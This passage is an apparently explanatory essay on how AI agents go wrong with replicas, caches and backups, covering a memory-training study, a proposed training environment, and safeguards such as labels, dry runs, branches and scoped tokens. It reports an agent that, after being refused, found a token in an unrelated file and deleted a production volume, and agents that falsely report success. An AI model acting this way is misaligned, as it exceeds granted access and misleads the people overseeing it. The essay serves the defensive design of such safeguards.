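In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) trained a model to keep its notes current. The agent reads a series of conversations and can carry only a short set of notes from each one to the next. It then answers a question about something that changed along the way. In one example, the user says they live in Chicago and later mentions a move to Atlanta. The agent earns the reward only if it answers Atlanta. The software can also subtract points for an outdated answer, but the published run didn't use this penalty.

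Answering questions from short notes about past conversations is hard even for strong models. On 78 questions from real conversational data, GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when it could see the full conversations and 77% when it had notes of at most 300 characters. In a test of GPT-4.1 mini on 25 questions, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about 2 conversations to 48. It stayed at 28% when the notes could be 24 times as long.

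For training, Patel used Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, and 2,000 invented histories. The reward rose from 0.66 to 0.97, after which the model could learn nothing more from the invented histories. On the 78 real questions, correct answers rose from 7 (9.0%) to 13 (16.7%). This is a single run, and a gain of six could be luck. A standard paired test puts the probability of a difference this large by chance at about 3% if the trained model still answered all seven of the original questions correctly, and about 7% if it got one of them wrong.

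Some errors also have little to do with outdated facts. When asked where a person named Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her, because its notes no longer contained the fact.

This training rewards trusting the latest statement, which works when a user reports a move but can fail with copies of data. In the shop example, an agent might read the correct address, Quay Street, from the primary at 12:00:04 and then Mill Lane from the replica a second later. If it has learned to prefer the text it read last, it would replace the right address with the wrong one, so it also needs to learn which source has authority.

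### A proposed training environment with real copies

No published training environment appears to combine working replicas, caches, sync and backups. What follows is a proposal for one.

Each episode would start real software, including a PostgreSQL primary with a delayed standby, a cache, a sync program with a cloud store, and backup storage. A generator would randomize the topology, including which folders sync, how long the standby is delayed, and whether the backups are on the same volume as the data. It would also assign names that don't reveal where the data lives. The agent would get an ordinary request, such as freeing disk space or correcting an address.

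A recorder outside the agent's reach would list every copy before the agent starts and again after all delays have run out. The reward could then be

*R* = *T* − *aD* − *bE* − *k*(*p* − *y*)² − *dn*

where *T* is 1 if the agent completes the task, *D* is the amount of protected data lost, *E* is the number of false statements in its final report, and *n* is the number of checks it makes. The constants *a*, *b*, *k* and *d* set the weight of each term. The squared term scores a prediction. Before the agent acts, a copy of it gives the probability *p* that a certain file would survive a certain deletion. The recorder tries the deletion in a copy of the environment and sets *y* to 1 if the file survives and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance is *q*, the expected penalty is smallest when the agent answers *p* = *q*, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence.

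The episodes should come in the matched pairs described earlier, where the right action in one is the opposite of the right action in the other, because otherwise training would reward a fixed habit such as never deleting anything. Developers should also keep some products out of training. An agent that does well with PostgreSQL and one sync program may have memorised how those two work, and a test on an unfamiliar database would show whether it has learned to look for the topology.

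The main obstacle is the time needed to build and check the generator that produces the topologies. Running the attempts would take far less time. If a run uses 2,000 topologies with eight attempts at each, and every attempt keeps its servers busy for five minutes, it needs 1,333 hours of server time, or about 13 hours with a hundred sets of servers running in parallel. A large laboratory could easily provide that. Mistakes in the generator would also harm training, because an agent rewarded for a wrong prediction would learn a false rule about where data goes.

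### Labels that give source, version, age and authority

Even a well-trained agent can't tell whether an address is current if the tool returns only "Mill Lane". The tool could return a label with the address. In this invented example, the label could show that the address was read from the shop's replica at 12:00:05.

| Field | Value | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Source | `customers` table, production, replica on host `db2` | Taking production for staging |
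| Version | Last log position the replica has replayed | Assuming that the agent's own write has arrived |
| Age | 8 seconds behind the primary | Reporting an old address as current |
| Authority | Not authoritative; the primary is on `db1` | Treating this value as final when two copies disagree |

Some of this information is easy to obtain. A PostgreSQL standby can report that it is a standby and how much of the log it has replayed. It can't determine on its own how much it is missing, so the tool also has to query the primary. A common shortcut is to report the time of the last replayed change, but if nothing has been written for an hour, a fully current standby can look an hour old. The labels "production" and "authoritative" come from whoever configured the tool, and that person may have been wrong.

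A cached entry's label has to include the age of its source as well as its own age. When the shop's clerk clears the cache too early, the replacement entry is new but still contains the outdated address.

In the research agenda *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (November 2026), Zhang argues for labels of this kind on a larger scale. Zhang says the data system should record the conditions behind each result when producing it, because software added on top can't reconstruct them later. The proposed "result descriptor" includes the version of the data, where the result came from, whether it is approximate and whether it is complete.

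In the agenda's main example, a user asks how many accounts could be reached from a given account in March. The database returns a first page of 100 rows and reports a total of 343. An agent that counts the rows will answer 100. To prevent this, a checking program certifies a claim only if it is true of every complete result consistent with the descriptor. The program certifies 343 as the total but not 100. If the first page contains 12 accounts of some type, the complete result could contain anywhere from 12 to 255, because 243 rows are missing. Moses uses the same test to determine what an agent knows.

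In the same example, someone corrects an error in the data on 10 March. The database has recorded which inputs the saved answer depended on, so it marks the answer as possibly stale before anyone uses it in a report. It has to check more than whether the correction changed one of the saved rows, because a correction can also add an account that was missing from them. If the system has lost the history it needs for this check, it should return "undecidable" instead of treating the answer as fresh.

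Zhang is sceptical of labels that an agent may disregard, writing that "a condition the consumer is free to ignore will be ignored." This slightly overstates the evidence, because the optional alerts in the file tests described earlier did help. The agents still got a third of the answers wrong, however, so the agenda pairs each recorded condition with a check that can hold back a claim or an action.

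No one has tried the whole agenda, but there are results for some parts of it. Zhang cites a preprint in which retrieval systems that were required to answer gave outdated values 15 to 40% of the time. A fixed rule for replacing old facts brought this close to zero. Patel's training produced a far smaller improvement on a different test. This suggests that software should replace old facts wherever the data has clear keys and dates, though conversations seldom have them.

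### Dry runs and database branches

Unlike a label on a read, a dry run can show at least part of what a deletion will reach, because the program lists the changes it would make without making them. `rsync --dry-run --delete` lists the files it would remove from the destination, and `git clean -n` lists the untracked files it would remove. In PostgreSQL, an agent can delete rows inside a transaction, check how many it deleted, and roll the transaction back.

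A dry run covers only what its own program controls. The list from `rsync` doesn't show that the destination is a synced folder and that the deletions will also be made in the cloud. The system can also change between the dry run and the real one. Terraform lets the user save a plan and apply exactly that plan later, and it rejects the plan if the state file has changed in the meantime. In the DataTalks.Club case, a destruction plan saved before the agent unpacked the old archive would have listed only the duplicates, and Terraform would have rejected that plan after the archive was unpacked.

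An agent can test its changes on a database branch, a writable copy that takes little time or space to create because it shares unchanged data with the original. A person or program then inspects the result before anyone repeats the changes on production. If the agent's credentials give it access only to the branch, its mistakes can't affect the production database.

Rehearsing a change on a database branch doesn't test its effects on systems outside the branch, such as caches, email and payments. The branch also adds another copy of the data with the same table names as production, so an agent can confuse the two. For example, it may correct a customer's order on the branch and report that the order is now right, even though the production record hasn't changed.

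Similarly, Zhang notes that rolling back the database doesn't restore the files, caches and outside services that the agent also changed. Under the agenda, every tool would declare whether its action is safe to repeat and how to reverse it, so that the software running the agent can delay irreversible steps until the end.

### Delayed deletion, narrow tokens and separate backups

With delayed deletion, a service hides the data at once but erases it only after a set period, such as Railway's current 48 hours. This helps only if somebody notices a wrong deletion in time. If discovery times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 24 hours, 86% of discoveries fall within 48 hours. If the mean is a week, only 25% do. The agent learns nothing from the delay unless the tool's reply gives the deadline. Adding the deadline would be simple and would also help the agent report correctly afterwards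 that recovery is possible.

An agent can't use a token limited to one environment to delete data in another. With a token for staging only, the agent in the PocketOS case couldn't have deleted the production volume, and the refusal would have shown that the volume was not in staging. But an agent that is refused access may look for another token, as that agent did when it found one in an unrelated file, so other tokens have to be out of its reach.

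Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such an arrangement for Claude Cowork. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, and the machine gets a reduced token for each session, which the company can revoke separately. The user can share a folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. The last option would block an `rm -rf`, though an agent that can write to a file may still be able to empty it. Anthropic adds that software must follow links before it checks whether a path is allowed, because a link inside a permitted folder can lead outside it. The Windows junctions in the September loss were links of this kind.

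Backups held under a separate account protect against errors that get past all other safeguards. The agent's credentials may allow it to add new backups but must not allow it to delete or overwrite old ones.

| Measure | What the agent can learn from it | What damage it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Source and version labels | Which copy it read and how old it is | None, unless a check enforces them |
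| Dry run | What this program would change | None, if the agent goes ahead anyway |
| Database branch | What a change does inside the database | Damage to production, if the agent can reach only the branch |
| Delayed deletion | The deadline for recovery, if the reply gives it | Losses that somebody notices in time |
| Token for one environment | That a refused target is outside the environment | Damage to every other environment |
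| Separate backup | Usually nothing | Loss of anything older than the last backup |

### Better models or safer systems

Developers disagree about where to put most of the effort. Anthropic argues for hard limits on what an agent can reach, because training and instructions "shape only what the agent tends to do". Such limits work even when the agent is wrong about where data lives. Supervision is a weaker substitute. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission requests, and an automatic mode that reviews the agent's actions catches roughly 83% of overeager ones, so about one in six gets through. Public training results offer even less of a guarantee, since a score of 0.90 for preserving a user's edits still leaves many failures.

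The argument for better models starts with errors that tokens, delays and backups can't prevent or undo. An agent may correct an address in an exported file instead of the original record, but it has permission to edit the file and no data is lost. It may also answer from a lagging replica, which only involves reading, or falsely report success, which only involves writing a message. Zhang concedes part of this argument, acknowledging that the proposed checks limit the consequences of a wrong plan but don't make the agent less likely to choose one.

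Those who favour safer systems can reply that systems can do more than block actions. A label can show that a value came from a replica, and a program can check a claim such as "the address is now Quay Street" against the primary before the user sees it. Code can also make decisions that models handle badly even when they have the right facts. In a study Zhang cites of agents choosing between given options, most wrong actions followed a correct reading of the situation. When the facts determined the right action, ordinary code that derived it from the model's reading was 96% to 100% accurate. Code could similarly enforce a rule against deleting a file that has no second copy.

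This answers the objection about stale answers and many false reports, but it does much less to answer the one about futile actions. Only the agent has read the request, so it has to infer that a user who asked for a corrected address meant the customer's record and not the exported file. Labels also exist only where somebody has added them, and agents will work with old databases, shared drives and other people's scripts for years. An agent in the habit of finding out which copy is authoritative would do so in all of them.

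An agent trained only on systems with an undo period could learn that a wrong deletion does little harm and that checking first is seldom worthwhile. That is correct for those systems, but the same habit would be dangerous on a server without an undo period.

The best way to divide effort between training and safeguards depends on how common quiet errors are and how much work each one wastes. Suppose a company's agents make 10 destructive errors a year, each destroying 400 hours of work, and 90 quiet errors, which are futile actions or uses of stale data. Safeguards that prevent 95% of the destructive losses leave 200 hours of damage plus all 90 quiet errors. Training that halves every kind of error leaves 2,000 hours of damage plus 45 quiet errors. Safeguards are the better choice unless a quiet error wastes more than 40 hours on average, which is unlikely for a wrong address. With 10,000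 quiet errors instead of 90, training is better if each one wastes more than about 22 minutes. Companies usually know when an agent has deleted a database, but to estimate the number of quiet errors, they would have to check a sample of ordinary answers and completed tasks against the authoritative copy of the data.
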